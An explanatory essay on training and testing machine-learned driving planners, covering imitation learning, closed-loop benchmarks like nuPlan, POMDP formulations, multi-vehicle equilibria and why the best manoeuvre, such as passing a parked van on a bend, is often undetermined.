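# Why the best driving behaviour is often unknown, and what this means for training and testing automated driving planners

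## How a driving planner is trained and tested

An automated vehicle drives itself for some or all of a journey. Its software must work out what surrounds the car, predict what other road users will do next, and decide where the car should go and how fast. The planner makes this last decision, and the car it controls is called the ego vehicle. Developers increasingly build planners by machine learning, so they need examples or scores of good driving for training, and a way to grade the result. Both require a judgement about what the car should have done, which is easy to make on an empty road, but competent drivers often disagree about it in ordinary town traffic.

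### What goes in and what comes out

A planner receives a description of the scene, and usually a route. The description covers the road layout, the signals and signs, the positions and speeds of other road users, any obstacles, and the areas the sensors cannot see. The planner then produces a trajectory, a sequence of positions over time that fixes the path and the speed. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) puts the usual planning horizon at about ten seconds. A controller turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking, and the planner makes a new plan as the scene changes.

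In a modular system, separate programs do different parts of this work. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) describes a modular planner that ran on vehicles in large cities, with sub-modules for choosing the route, forecasting how objects will move, assigning costs, finding a path and refining it into a trajectory. In an end-to-end system, developers train the whole chain from sensor data to trajectory together, so that every part adapts to the final driving output. In their survey of the field, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), Guan, Liu and colleagues point out that many end-to-end systems still contain internal maps and lists of objects. Both designs usually produce a trajectory that somebody has to judge.

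### Two kinds of ground truth

Machine learning needs a set of correct answers, which engineers call ground truth. These answers are fairly reliable for perception, the part of the system that recognises objects. For example, a human labeller sees a shape on two wheels at the edge of the road in a camera image and marks it as a cyclist. If a second labeller disagrees, one of them is wrong about a fact, and they can check it against later frames, the laser scan, or in principle the street itself.

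Now suppose the ego vehicle stayed behind the cyclist for half a minute and then turned onto another road. We can't tell from the recording whether it should have overtaken, because the recording shows only what happened when it stayed behind. Even if we had recordings of both outcomes, two sensible people could disagree about whether saving twenty seconds justified passing with a little less room.

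Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues (2021) introduced *nuPlan*, a large planning dataset and benchmark from the driverless-car company Motional. They credit large human-labelled datasets with much of the recent progress in perception, but planning at that time still relied mainly on hand-engineered systems. They also give two examples of ambiguity. At a junction, turning left and turning right are equally likely until the car's route is known. A car joining another lane can merge at once or a little later, and both are valid even when the route is known. A program that forecasts other drivers can list several likely futures, but a planner normally has to commit to one.

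Some behaviour labels are certain, since everyone would agree that needlessly hitting a cyclist is wrong. Once the plainly bad manoeuvres are ruled out, it is often unclear which of the remaining ones is best.

### Training

The most common data for training and testing planners is the recorded trajectory, meaning what the driver of a data-collection vehicle actually did. For nuPlan, Motional planned to release 1,500 hours of driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Driving habits differ among these cities. Caesar and colleagues mention that double parking is common in Boston and that Pittsburgh has a local custom about who goes first on a left turn. A planner that faithfully copied Pittsburgh drivers would learn a habit that could surprise people in other states.

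Imitation learning trains a planner to reproduce such recordings. In its simplest form, the training program takes one moment from a recording and gives the planner only the information available to the car by then. The planner proposes a trajectory for the next few seconds. The program measures how far the proposal lies from the recorded trajectory, adjusts the planner's internal parameters to reduce that distance, and moves on to another moment. A large part of the method's appeal is that nobody needs to label anything by hand, because the driver's recorded trajectory serves as the target. Guan and colleagues find that imitation learning is still the dominant source of training signal in 2026.

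The recording serves as the reference behaviour, the standard for judging the planner's choices. This assumes that the driver drove well. Guan and colleagues describe a recorded trajectory as "one human driver's realization under one interaction history", and warn that after even a small deviation the recorded future may no longer be possible or desirable. Some developers replace the human with an expert program that drives in simulation. The planner then learns whatever the people who wrote the program considered good driving.

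Another way to train a planner is to use a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour, and search for behaviour with a high score. In reinforcement learning, the usual method, the planner tries out actions, typically in simulation, and training strengthens those that led to better scores. Engineers who design controllers by hand often reverse the sign and write the formula as a cost to minimise. *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gerdes and Thornton, 2016) gives a small example with two weighted terms. One adds up the squared distance between the car's path and a desired path, and the other adds up the changes in steering angle. With a heavy weight on steering, the car turns the wheel gently and drifts a little from the path, while with a light one it follows the path closely but the ride is less smooth.

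That formula uses no recording, but it still depends on a reference behaviour, because somebody drew the desired path and decided how much drift to accept for a smoother ride. A realistic reward function has more such terms, for progress, collisions, comfort and traffic rules, and each weight reflects a judgement about how to drive.

### Testing

An open-loop test replays a recording of a human driver. At each moment the planner submits a trajectory, and the test scores it, usually by its distance from the recorded one. The recording is again the reference behaviour. These tests are inexpensive and easy to repeat, but the car follows the recorded path whatever the planner submits, so they cannot show whether the planner would recover from its own mistakes.

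In a closed-loop test, a simulated controller follows the planned trajectory, and the planner has to continue from wherever the ego vehicle ends up. nuPlan distinguishes two versions. In the non-reactive version, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does, which can cause unrealistic crashes. For example, if the planner stops where the human driver kept going, the recorded car behind may drive into the ego vehicle. In the reactive version, a model steers the other vehicles so that they can respond. This avoids those unrealistic crashes, but the test then relies on an assumption about how other drivers behave when somebody stops in front of them.

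The choice of test can change which planner scores higher. In *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a follow-up to nuPlan, a simple car-following planner scored below a learned one in the open-loop test but above it in both closed-loop tests.

A closed-loop test can run without a recorded answer, but grading it requires some standard. Caesar and colleagues proposed checks on traffic-rule violations, comfort and progress towards the goal, along with several measures of similarity to a human driver, including whether the planner and the human made the same decision at crosswalks and at turns across traffic. They left open how to combine all this into one result, a choice that could by itself change which of two planners ranks higher. The possibilities included a weighted sum and a ranking of the checks, and they invited other researchers to help decide.

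### A van in the lane

A delivery van has stopped in the ego vehicle's lane on a two-way street with one lane in each direction and a solid centre line. The van's driver has left to deliver a parcel. The road bends beyond the van, so the ego vehicle can't see far ahead. It can wait behind the van, creep forward for a better view, or cross the line and pass.

The ego vehicle's passenger wants to reach the destination and may have a train to catch, but might be alarmed if the car moved into the oncoming lane just before a bend. The driver behind probably wants the ego vehicle to proceed, both out of impatience and because waiting makes the next driver's pass longer. Gerdes and Thornton observe that a car stopped behind an obstacle combines with it to form a larger obstacle for everyone who follows.

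The oncoming driver wants an empty lane, but the ego vehicle may not see far enough ahead to guarantee one. If passing the van takes five seconds, a car approaching at 30 mph covers about 67 metres in that time. An ego vehicle that can see only 40 metres of road could therefore pull out with a clear view and still meet that car before returning to its own side. As a compromise, it could creep towards the centre line, where the van hides less of the road, but this may leave the nose of a slow car in the path of someone coming round the bend.

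Traffic law varies by country and often uses terms that have no numerical definition. In Britain, drivers generally must not cross double white lines when the nearer line is solid, but rule 129 in the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* allows them to pass a stationary vehicle "if necessary, provided the road is clear". It is unclear whether passing a stopped van becomes necessary after ten seconds or only once its driver has evidently left for a while, and whether a road counts as clear when only the visible part is known to be empty. Under rule 126, all drivers, including oncoming ones, should be able to stop well within the distance they can see to be clear, but the ego vehicle cannot be sure that an oncoming driver will comply. The lines may also be a warning of poor visibility. The Hong Kong Transport Department explains that double white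 lines separate opposing traffic where the view is limited, and tells drivers not to cross them when the nearer one is solid.

D'Amato and colleagues would have automated vehicles in the United States obey explicit traffic rules unless a collision is imminent, which a parked van does not make it. But where the traffic code lets drivers cross a double yellow line to get round an obstruction, they would let the software treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and pass it when that is reasonably safe. One of the group, the Stanford engineer J. Christian Gerdes, had earlier been less strict about crossing the line. In 2016 he and Thornton noted that city drivers routinely cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked vehicle, and suggested that automated vehicles might likewise weigh traffic rules against other aims. In an interview, Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving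 Cars*, he accepts breaking the law only to avoid a collision.

The German federal government's 2021 bill on autonomous driving, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, discusses almost the same situation, a standing obstacle on a two-lane road with a solid line. According to its explanatory notes, human drivers check for oncoming traffic and go round one after another. The government did not expect early automated vehicles to manage this alone. Under the bill, a vehicle that could continue only by breaking traffic law must put itself into a safe state, propose a manoeuvre and send data to a human supervisor, who decides whether to approve the manoeuvre. The vehicle must still refuse any manoeuvre set by the supervisor that would endanger people. The bill became law that year, and the accompanying regulation, which the online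 reference Verkehrslexikon reproduces as amended in May 2026, still covers the supervisor's duties. In Germany, the judgement may therefore fall to a remote supervisor whose view is limited by the same bend.

A developer cannot leave the matter open, because the car will do something in any case. Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car on a two-lane road with an obstacle in its lane. When they made the lane boundaries absolute limits, the car braked to a stop and stayed there. When they instead gave crossing a boundary a penalty, the car could go round the obstacle on whichever side had the lower penalty. Their road had a shoulder the car could use, which the van's street lacks. Where poor visibility might hide oncoming traffic, they thought it could be wrong to reduce the penalty for crossing the line, however much the passenger wanted to move. They did not specify how far the car should be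 able to see or how long it should wait before crossing, and hoped that programmers, regulators and road users would debate such priorities openly.

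## What makes a manoeuvre optimal, and why it is often unknown

In Gerdes and Thornton's simulation, the same car on the same road either stopped behind an obstacle or drove round it, depending on how they treated the lane boundaries. Each trajectory was the best available under its own formula. An engineer who calls a manoeuvre optimal therefore has to state four assumptions: an objective, a belief about facts the car can't observe, a time horizon, and a model of how other road users will behave. An optimal policy is the way of choosing actions that has the highest expected value given all four.

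### The formula

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, applied this idea from operations research to robots that can't fully observe their surroundings. The framework is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. Other drivers' styles and intentions are unknown, which makes each decision harder, and *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) gives this as a reason for using POMDPs in traffic.

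A policy, written π, is a rule that picks an action for whatever the planner currently believes. Its value is

V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], with t running from 0 to H − 1

and the optimal policy is the one with the highest value. The symbols mean the following:

- sₜ is the state of the world at step t, including anything out of sight, such as a motorcycle beyond the bend.
- aₜ is the action at that step, for example waiting, creeping forward or passing.
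- R is the reward function, which expresses the objective.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At exactly 1, all steps count equally.
- H is the horizon, the number of steps that the calculation covers.
- E is the expected value, an average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability.

The probabilities in that average come from three places. The belief, b, gives the probability of each possible present state. A transition function, T(s, a, s′), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and it contains the model of other road users, since their movements are a large part of what changes. An observation function, O(s′, a, o), gives the probability that the sensors will then report o. After each action and observation, the planner updates its belief:

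b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ P(o | a, b)

For each possible new state, the planner adds up the probabilities of having reached it from each old state, then multiplies the total by how likely the new state was to produce the latest observation. Dividing by P(o | a, b), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new beliefs add up to one. Kaelbling and colleagues treat these beliefs as subjective probabilities, so two cars with different sensors can hold different beliefs about the same street without either having made a mistake.

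*HyPlan* (2025) defines these terms for a driving planner. The car observes its own state completely, but it observes other road users' positions only when nothing blocks the view, and it never observes their speeds or destinations. The reward favours reaching the goal quickly and heavily penalises collisions and near misses. The discount factor is 0.98, so a reward 34 steps away counts for about half as much as an immediate one.

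The formula treats looking and moving alike, because almost any action both changes the situation and reveals something about it. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues' paper, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and an agent can open a door or listen first. When listening identifies the correct side 85% of the time, the optimal policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other. With 65% accuracy, the required lead rises to five. The formula can similarly be used to work out how long a car should creep and look before it passes a parked van, but the answer depends on how good the view is.

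### The van, with invented numbers

The earlier delivery van example shows how easily the best choice can change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a crash carries a penalty of 1,000,000 units and each second of delay a penalty of 1 unit. Passing now has a 1 in 10,000 risk of a crash. Waiting has no risk, and the van will leave after 60 seconds. The expected penalty is 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100 units for passing and 60 units for waiting, so the car should wait.

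| Assumptions | Cost of waiting | Expected cost of passing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 60 | 100 | Wait |
| Delay costs 2 units per second | 120 | 100 | Pass |
| Delay costs 1 unit, crash risk is halved | 60 | 50 | Pass |
| Delay costs 2 units, horizon is 8 seconds | 16 | 100 | Wait |

Each of these changes is plausible. The developer might set the penalty for delay at 2 units per second to count the time of the driver behind as well as the passenger's. The lower crash risk might come from a different model of other road users, which assumes that oncoming drivers will usually brake in time.

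The last row uses the horizon of a real planner, which looks eight seconds ahead (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *Vec-QMDP*). Only 16 units of delay then enter the calculation, so waiting is clearly the better-scoring choice. The planner would choose to wait each time it replanned, for as long as the van stayed, unless its developer added an estimate of the costs beyond the horizon.

### Missing facts, disputed objectives and ties

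Saying that nobody knows the right manoeuvre can mean several things. Sometimes it means the car lacks a fact. Suppose the 1 in 10,000 risk combines a 1 in 100 chance that a car is approaching out of sight with a 1 in 100 chance that passing in front of it ends in a crash. Passing then has an expected cost of zero if the road is empty and 10,000 units if a car is coming. A planner that could see round the bend would pass 99 times in 100 and wait once, at an average cost of 0.6 units, compared with 60 for waiting every time. Creeping forward for five seconds would bring the average down to 5.6, provided it gave a full view at no risk. There is a right manoeuvre in each case, and a mirror on the bend might be enough to show which one it is.

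Two planners could have the same facts about the street and still choose different manoeuvres because their objectives differ. In the Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Ludwick, speaking for the driverless-taxi company Waymo, points out that road rules can conflict. A driver shouldn't cross a double yellow line but shouldn't obstruct traffic either. Waymo's cars now cross the line to get round a stopped delivery truck, as he says a human would. The planner in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* penalises crossing a solid yellow line so heavily that it will do so only to avoid a collision it couldn't otherwise avoid.

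Shetiya, Vyas and Renukuntla (2024) write in *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems* that a suitable objective function is "quite difficult to define", partly because comfort and perceived safety are hard to measure and to balance against other aims. Developers still have to decide what counts as good driving, by writing a reward function, ranking rules or asking human raters, who may disagree.

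Ties are much less troubling. If a cardboard box lies in the middle of an empty one-way street with equal room on both sides, passing on the left is as good as passing on the right. There is no single best trajectory, even if everyone agrees on the facts and the objective. Exact ties are probably rare, but near-ties are common, because shifting a path by ten centimetres or braking a tenth of a second later often changes the expected cost by less than anybody can estimate. A developer can let the planner choose either option, but a test that accepts only one will wrongly penalise a planner that chooses the other.

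### Two cars at a narrow gap

Sometimes the best action depends on what another road user will do, and that person is waiting to see what the ego vehicle does. Suppose two cars approach a gap between parked vehicles from opposite ends, and the gap is wide enough for only one. The table gives invented costs for each combination of entering and waiting. If both enter, one has to reverse, and if both wait, they lose time until somebody moves.

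| | Car B goes | Car B waits |
|---|---|---|
| Car A goes | A: 100, B: 100 | A: 0, B: 10 |
| Car A waits | A: 10, B: 0 | A: 30, B: 30 |

A should go if B waits and wait if B goes. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of trajectories, one for each vehicle, in which no vehicle can lower its own cost by changing only its own trajectory. The table has two such equilibria, the combinations in which exactly one car goes, and nothing in it favours one over the other.

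A could try to estimate the probability that B will go. With these numbers, A should go only if that probability is below one in four. But B may be making the same estimate about A, and both estimates change as soon as either car moves.

*Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes a simulation in which two automated cars approached a narrowing, each predicting that the other would keep its speed. Both stopped short of the gap and stayed there. Stopping was reasonable given each car's prediction, but the predictions were wrong because both cars were reacting to each other. When the planners allowed for each other's reactions, both cars got through. One joint solution was clearly best in that layout, but a symmetrical encounter has no single solution that is clearly best. *MultiNash-PF* (2024) includes a simple example,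 in which two vehicles approaching head-on can both move to their right or both to their left.

In *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much agreement between vehicles matters. They cite news reports of automated vehicles from the same company blocking one another at narrow junctions and in car parks. In their simulation, two cars met in a narrow corridor where either could pull into a side space to let the other through. Each car lost 1 point per step and 100 for a collision, and gained 20 for reaching its goal.

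Qi and colleagues ran each pairing of strategies 100 times. Every run succeeded when both cars had committed in advance to the same equilibrium, and every run failed when they had committed to different ones. A rule giving priority to the car nearer the conflict area succeeded in 76% of runs when both cars followed it. It failed when the cars were about equally near and noise and delay caused them to assign priority differently. Against a car that had already committed to a role, the rule succeeded in only 48% to 65% of runs. Qi and colleagues write that in games of this kind "no single quantity ranks a joint maneuver as desirable".

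Their own method succeeded in every run of every pairing. It keeps both equilibria available, estimates from the other car's motion which role that car is taking, and steers the ego vehicle towards the opposite role. Small differences between the cars grow until one goes and the other gives way. The method handles only two cars and a two-way choice at a time, and it assumes that the other car will take one of the two roles. Still, it suggests a developer can specify how to respond well at a gap even when nobody knows in advance which car should go first. A recording in which the ego vehicle gave way is little evidence of whether it should give way to a driver who has already stopped.

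Frequent replanning may not prevent collisions when vehicles choose different equilibria. Engle and colleagues had vehicles follow trajectories from different equilibria, and most of the tested cases ended in collisions. When each vehicle instead replanned at every step, using the equilibrium that suited it best, almost all the scenarios still produced a collision. In a merge across several lanes, they obtained equilibria ranging from an aggressive merge to an over-cautious one by changing the weights in a shared objective. Choosing among equilibria can therefore raise the dispute about objectives again.

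An equilibrium can also be a poor guide to sensible behaviour. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) describes a car park whose only entrance fits one car at a time. The drivers follow a priority rule, and if anybody breaks it, all the others stop permanently. Nobody gains by breaking the rule, so this is a Nash equilibrium, but it relies on a threat that drivers who need to get somewhere wouldn't carry out.

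### Too little time to compute

A best action may exist but take too long to find. The exact method that Kaelbling and colleagues described became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 possible observations. Traffic has far more states. Ten cars that can each be in any of ten places have ten billion possible arrangements, even without counting their speeds or intentions.

Practical planners therefore simplify the problem. At each step, Jin and colleagues' planner considers nine actions: three reference paths, each unshifted or shifted one metre to the left or right. Four two-second steps give 6,561 possible sequences. The planner also samples 64 possible futures for the surrounding traffic, which makes about 420,000 combinations, and it searches only some of them.

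A planner has little time to choose a manoeuvre. Jin and colleagues give 100 milliseconds as the conventional planning cycle. In their tests, Hi-Drive, an earlier planner of the same general kind, took 503 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres. Their own planner took 14 milliseconds, or about 20 centimetres of travel, and its driving scores were slightly higher than Hi-Drive's. Engle and colleagues' search for equilibria takes seconds, so they compute a solution once and carry it out without replanning.

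The planner is faster partly because it uses the processor efficiently, and partly because it simplifies the problem by treating all uncertainty as resolved after the first action. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can't fully capture the value of acting to gather information. Behind the van, such a calculation would assign little value to creeping forward for a better view, because it assumes that all uncertainty will soon be resolved anyway.

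When they allowed up to 100 milliseconds, the scores levelled off at about 14, so more time would probably add little on that benchmark. But the best action in the simplified problem may differ from the best action on the street. *Hybrid Imitation-Learning Motion Planner for Urban Driving* (2024) also notes that planners that start with one trajectory and improve it step by step often settle on a local optimum, a trajectory that is better than similar ones but may be worse than a very different one. For example, such a planner might find the best way to wait behind the van but never find the better option of passing it.

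### Foresight and hindsight

Under the original invented numbers, waiting is better than passing the van. If the ego vehicle passes anyway, it gets through 9,999 times in 10,000 and saves a minute. Almost all of these passes turn out better than waiting would have, but every one was a mistake given what the planner could have known at the time. If the penalty for delay is instead 2 units per second, passing is the right decision, but one pass in 10,000 still ends in a crash.

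The formula scores an action by averaging over everything that might happen, given the belief at the time. A recording leaves out the actions the driver rejected, as in the cyclist example, and shows only one possible outcome of the chosen action. It doesn't show the near miss that would have happened if an oncoming car had arrived three seconds earlier.

Collecting more recordings is of limited help in estimating a small crash risk. If passing carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of a crash, there is about a 37% chance that 10,000 recorded passes will include none. If the risk is half as large, the chance is about 61%. Recording 10,000 passes without a crash is therefore weak evidence about which risk is correct, even though the choice between waiting and passing depends on that risk.

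In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) used nuPlan to test whether a planner would choose well if it knew exactly what everybody else was going to do. They took several planners that combine prediction with planning and replaced the predictions with the true future movements of the ten nearest road users.

In one scene, the ego vehicle is crossing a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road. The planner, DTPP, builds a tree of possible trajectories, predicts how other road users would respond to each, and ranks the trajectories with a learned cost function. DTPP hit the pedestrian when it was given the other road users' true movements, but avoided the collision when it used its own predictions, which Distelzweig and colleagues describe as noisy and inaccurate.

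The wider results were mixed. On Val14, a set of 1,118 mostly ordinary nuPlan scenes, using true movements lowered DTPP's score in reactive simulation from 68.23 to 64.04 out of 100, but slightly raised the score of another planner, DIPP, from 77.65 to 79.02. Both planners did much worse with no predictions at all, so information about the future helped them somewhat. On interPlan, a set of 80 harder scenes, true movements lowered DTPP's overall score from 37.27 to 25.12 but improved its collision record, which suggests that the collision with the pedestrian was not typical.

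DTPP's run with the inaccurate forecast turned out better for the pedestrian, but this does not show that accurate information is harmful, or that nobody knew what the car should do about the pedestrian. A planner that used information well would do at least as well on average with an accurate forecast, because it could always ignore the extra information. Distelzweig and colleagues therefore attribute the results to planners that make poor use of predictions. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) reports a related mismatch between the usual measures of prediction error and how well a car drives with those predictions.

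The experiment also shows why the true future is hard to define in traffic. Other drivers react to the ego vehicle, so their movements aren't settled until it acts. PDM-Closed, a simpler planner, works from one fixed forecast, so Distelzweig and colleagues could not give it the true movements in reactive simulation. DTPP could receive a different response for each candidate trajectory, but only from the simulated vehicles, because the pedestrians in nuPlan repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does.

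### Does this matter if most driving is routine?

The case for saying that the best manoeuvre is often unknown rests on four premises:

1. A manoeuvre is optimal only relative to an objective, a belief, a horizon and a model of other road users.
2. In some traffic situations, neither the law nor the evidence settles all four.
3. In some of those situations, reasonable ways of settling them favour different manoeuvres.
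4. A recording can't settle them, because it shows one action and one outcome and leaves out what the driver wanted and believed.

If these are true, then in such situations nobody can name a single best manoeuvre without first choosing some of the assumptions.

The third premise is the most open to challenge, and it has limits. If passing the van carried a 1 in 100 risk of a crash, its expected crash cost would be 10,000 units. Passing would be justified only if delay cost more than 166 units per second, and it is hard to imagine a reasonable developer choosing a figure that high when a crash costs 1,000,000 units.

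A sceptic could accept all four premises but object that ambiguous situations are rare. Most driving consists of staying in a lane, keeping a safe distance and stopping at red lights, where the right action is obvious. The benchmark results support this objection. PDM-Closed follows the centre of its lane, tries 15 variations in speed and sideways position, and picks the one with the best score. It reached 92.28 on Val14, well ahead of DTPP and DIPP.

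On interPlan the same planner scored 41.88. The interPlan scenes include parked vehicles to drive round, pedestrians stepping into the road, and lane changes in dense traffic. The drop shows that skill in routine driving doesn't carry over to rare and interactive situations, but it doesn't show that the best manoeuvres there are unknown. PDM-Closed never proposes a trajectory in another lane. When Distelzweig and colleagues added such proposals, the score rose to 63.66, so some of the failures came from not considering a fairly obvious manoeuvre. The example of the van and the narrow gap is better evidence that the best manoeuvre can be in doubt.

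Even rare situations become numerous over enough miles. Waymo's vehicles have driven 100 million driverless miles, according to the Wall Street Journal article. At a hypothetical rate of one ambiguous situation every 1,000 miles, a fleet would meet 100,000 of them over that distance.

Harder scenes also separate good planners more clearly. In Jin and colleagues' reactive tests on Val14, their planner scored 93.22, Hi-Drive 93.01, and PDM-Hybrid, a relative of PDM-Closed, 92.14. On a set of 272 harder scenes, the scores were 84.23, 83.07 and 76.12. The gap between first and last grew from about one point to eight, so a developer choosing between these planners would learn most from the harder scenes, where it is hardest to agree on a scoring standard.

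## Recorded human driving as the training target

A developer who can't say which manoeuvre is best can copy what a person did. Imitation learning does this, on the assumption that what the recorded driver did is what the planner should do. For any one moment in a recording, the assumption is safe if four things are true:

- The driver was competent.
- The driver wanted what the developer wants from the planner.
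- The driver had the same information that the planner will have.
- No other manoeuvre was equally good.

All four usually hold on an empty, straight road, but any of them can fail behind a parked van on a bend, and the recording doesn't show which ones failed.

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest form of imitation learning, described earlier, is called behaviour cloning. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, write it as a search for the settings θ that minimise the total error over all recorded moments:

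θ* = arg min Σᵢ ℓ( π(oᵢ, cᵢ; θ), aᵢ )

- oᵢ is what the sensors reported at moment i.
- cᵢ is a route command, such as "turn left at the next junction".
- aᵢ is what the demonstrator did. Codevilla and colleagues used steering, throttle and brake, while most current planners use a recorded trajectory.
- π is the planner, and θ stands for its adjustable parameters.
- ℓ is the loss, a measure of how far the planner's output lies from aᵢ.

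The route command specifies which way the planner should turn at a junction. But it is the same whether a driver passes the van after ten seconds or after thirty, so it doesn't determine when the planner should pass.

The usual losses also do not account for the consequences of an error. If the planned path lies 30 cm from the recorded one, the loss is the same whether the error takes the car towards a cyclist or away from one.

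### The average of two good answers

Suppose an obstacle lies in the middle of a wide one-way street. Half the recorded drivers pass with the centre of the car 2 m to its left, and half pass 2 m to its right. Nothing in the planner's inputs shows which side a driver will choose. If the planner outputs a single sideways position x, measured in metres from the obstacle, its average squared error is

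½(x − 2)² + ½(x + 2)² = x² + 4

This is smallest at x = 0, where the car drives straight into the obstacle.

| Planned position | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m left | 8 | 2 | Passes |
| 1 m left | 5 | 2 | Hits |
| Centre | 4 | 2 | Hits |
| 2 m right | 8 | 2 | Passes |

If the car is 1.8 m wide and the obstacle 1 m wide, the car needs an offset of at least 1.4 m to get past. Squared error produces that offset only if at least 85% of the drivers chose the same side. Absolute error does better when the split is uneven, because it is lowest at the majority's choice. When the split is even, absolute error gives the same score to every position between the two groups, including positions where the car hits the obstacle.

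The planner avoids averaging when its inputs explain the drivers' choices. If drivers always chose the side with more room, for example, it could learn to do the same. Averaging is therefore most dangerous where two manoeuvres are about equally good. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) calls the fault "mode averaging" and treats it as a standard weakness of planners that predict one trajectory.

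### Several outputs and a choice among them

A planner can avoid averaging by proposing several trajectories. *PlanWAM* (2026) trains its proposals with a best-of-K loss. The planner outputs K candidates, and the training program measures how far each lies from the recording and corrects only the closest one. In the obstacle example, one candidate can end up 2 m to the left and another 2 m to the right. One of them then matches the recording whichever side the driver chose, and the loss falls to zero.

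Diffusion planners start from random numbers and turn them into a trajectory through a series of small corrections, so different starting numbers can lead to different manoeuvres. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) compares them with single-output planners in closed-loop tests. Diffusion reduced infractions involving moving road users, however the planner represented its trajectory. The combination with the highest success rate used diffusion and planned the path separately from the speed. It completed slightly less of its routes because it was less likely to make progress by committing an infraction.

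Both methods still learn from one recorded trajectory per scene, so they learn little about the alternatives. *DiffusionDriveV2* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines a planner called DiffusionDrive, which builds its candidates around typical trajectories such as going straight or turning left. Training improves only the candidate nearest to the recording, so the others can take almost any shape, and many collide with something.

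*DIVER* (Song, Liu et al., 2025) describes the opposite failure, in which all the candidates bunch around the recording. It argues that when a scene has only one recorded trajectory, a model fits the data best by putting all its probability on that trajectory. This holds exactly for a planner that treats every scene as unique. But real planners treat similar scenes alike, and recordings of many similar obstacles will include some drivers who went left and others who went right, so the candidates can keep some variety. How much they keep depends on how closely the model fits each scene.

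The car can follow only one trajectory, so the planner has to choose among the candidates. *MeanFuser* (2026) describes some planners that use hand-written scoring rules and others that learn a scoring function. MeanFuser's own planner has a module that either picks a candidate or builds a new trajectory from them. PlanWAM runs every candidate through a simulator, which checks collisions, driving off the road, progress and comfort, among other things, and then trains the planner to predict the results. PlanWAM uses distance from the recording to generate candidates, but not to pick the best one.

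This reopens the question of what the best behaviour is, which the recording was supposed to answer. The simulator may give both passing left and passing right a perfect score, which is harmless. But choosing between waiting behind the van and passing it again depends on how somebody has weighed progress against risk. Zou and colleagues also warn that the component that selects a trajectory, which is usually much smaller than the one that generates the candidates, may fail in unfamiliar scenes, where it has the most bad candidates to reject.

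### States that good drivers never enter

A competent driver rarely drifts half a metre out of lane or approaches a stopped car too fast. Recordings therefore contain few examples of how to recover from such positions, although a planner that makes small mistakes will reach them. Recordings also lack any manoeuvre that the demonstrator never performs. Codevilla and colleagues trained their planner on a simulated expert that never overtook or changed lanes, so the training data contained no examples of passing a parked van.

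Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Suppose a drive has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the planner differs from the expert with probability ε at each step while it is in situations that the expert would visit. If J is the expected total cost of a drive, π the planner and π* the expert, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

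Roughly, the square arises as follows. The planner can make a mistake at any of T steps, with probability ε each time, so the chance of at least one mistake is at most Tε. After a mistake, the planner may be in a situation the recordings don't cover, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, which can be up to T steps. Multiplying Tε by T gives T²ε.

At ten decisions a second, a ten-second drive has 100 steps. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the expected extra cost would be 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step, but the bound allows up to 10. For a one-minute drive, the figures are 0.6 and 360. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, meaning that some problems reach it.

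Their remedy, DAgger, collects the missing labels. The planner first learns from the expert's own driving. Then it drives, and the expert labels each situation it reached with what it should have done. The developers add these labels to the data, train the planner again and repeat. If the planner's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself, and a good driver could recover from any single mistake at a cost of at most u, the extra cost is at most uTε. This bound grows in proportion to T when recovery adds little cost, as is usually the case after a small drift on an empty road.

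Ross and colleagues did this in a racing game, where it is safe. On public roads, it would mean letting a poor planner get into dangerous situations. A milder version uses the moments when a human operator takes over. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small correction module on such takeovers. With two hours of human data, they raised a robot's success rate at inserting a plug into a socket from 10.0% to 53.3%. In a car, a takeover shows what the human preferred at that moment, but the same doubts about that person's objective and information apply.

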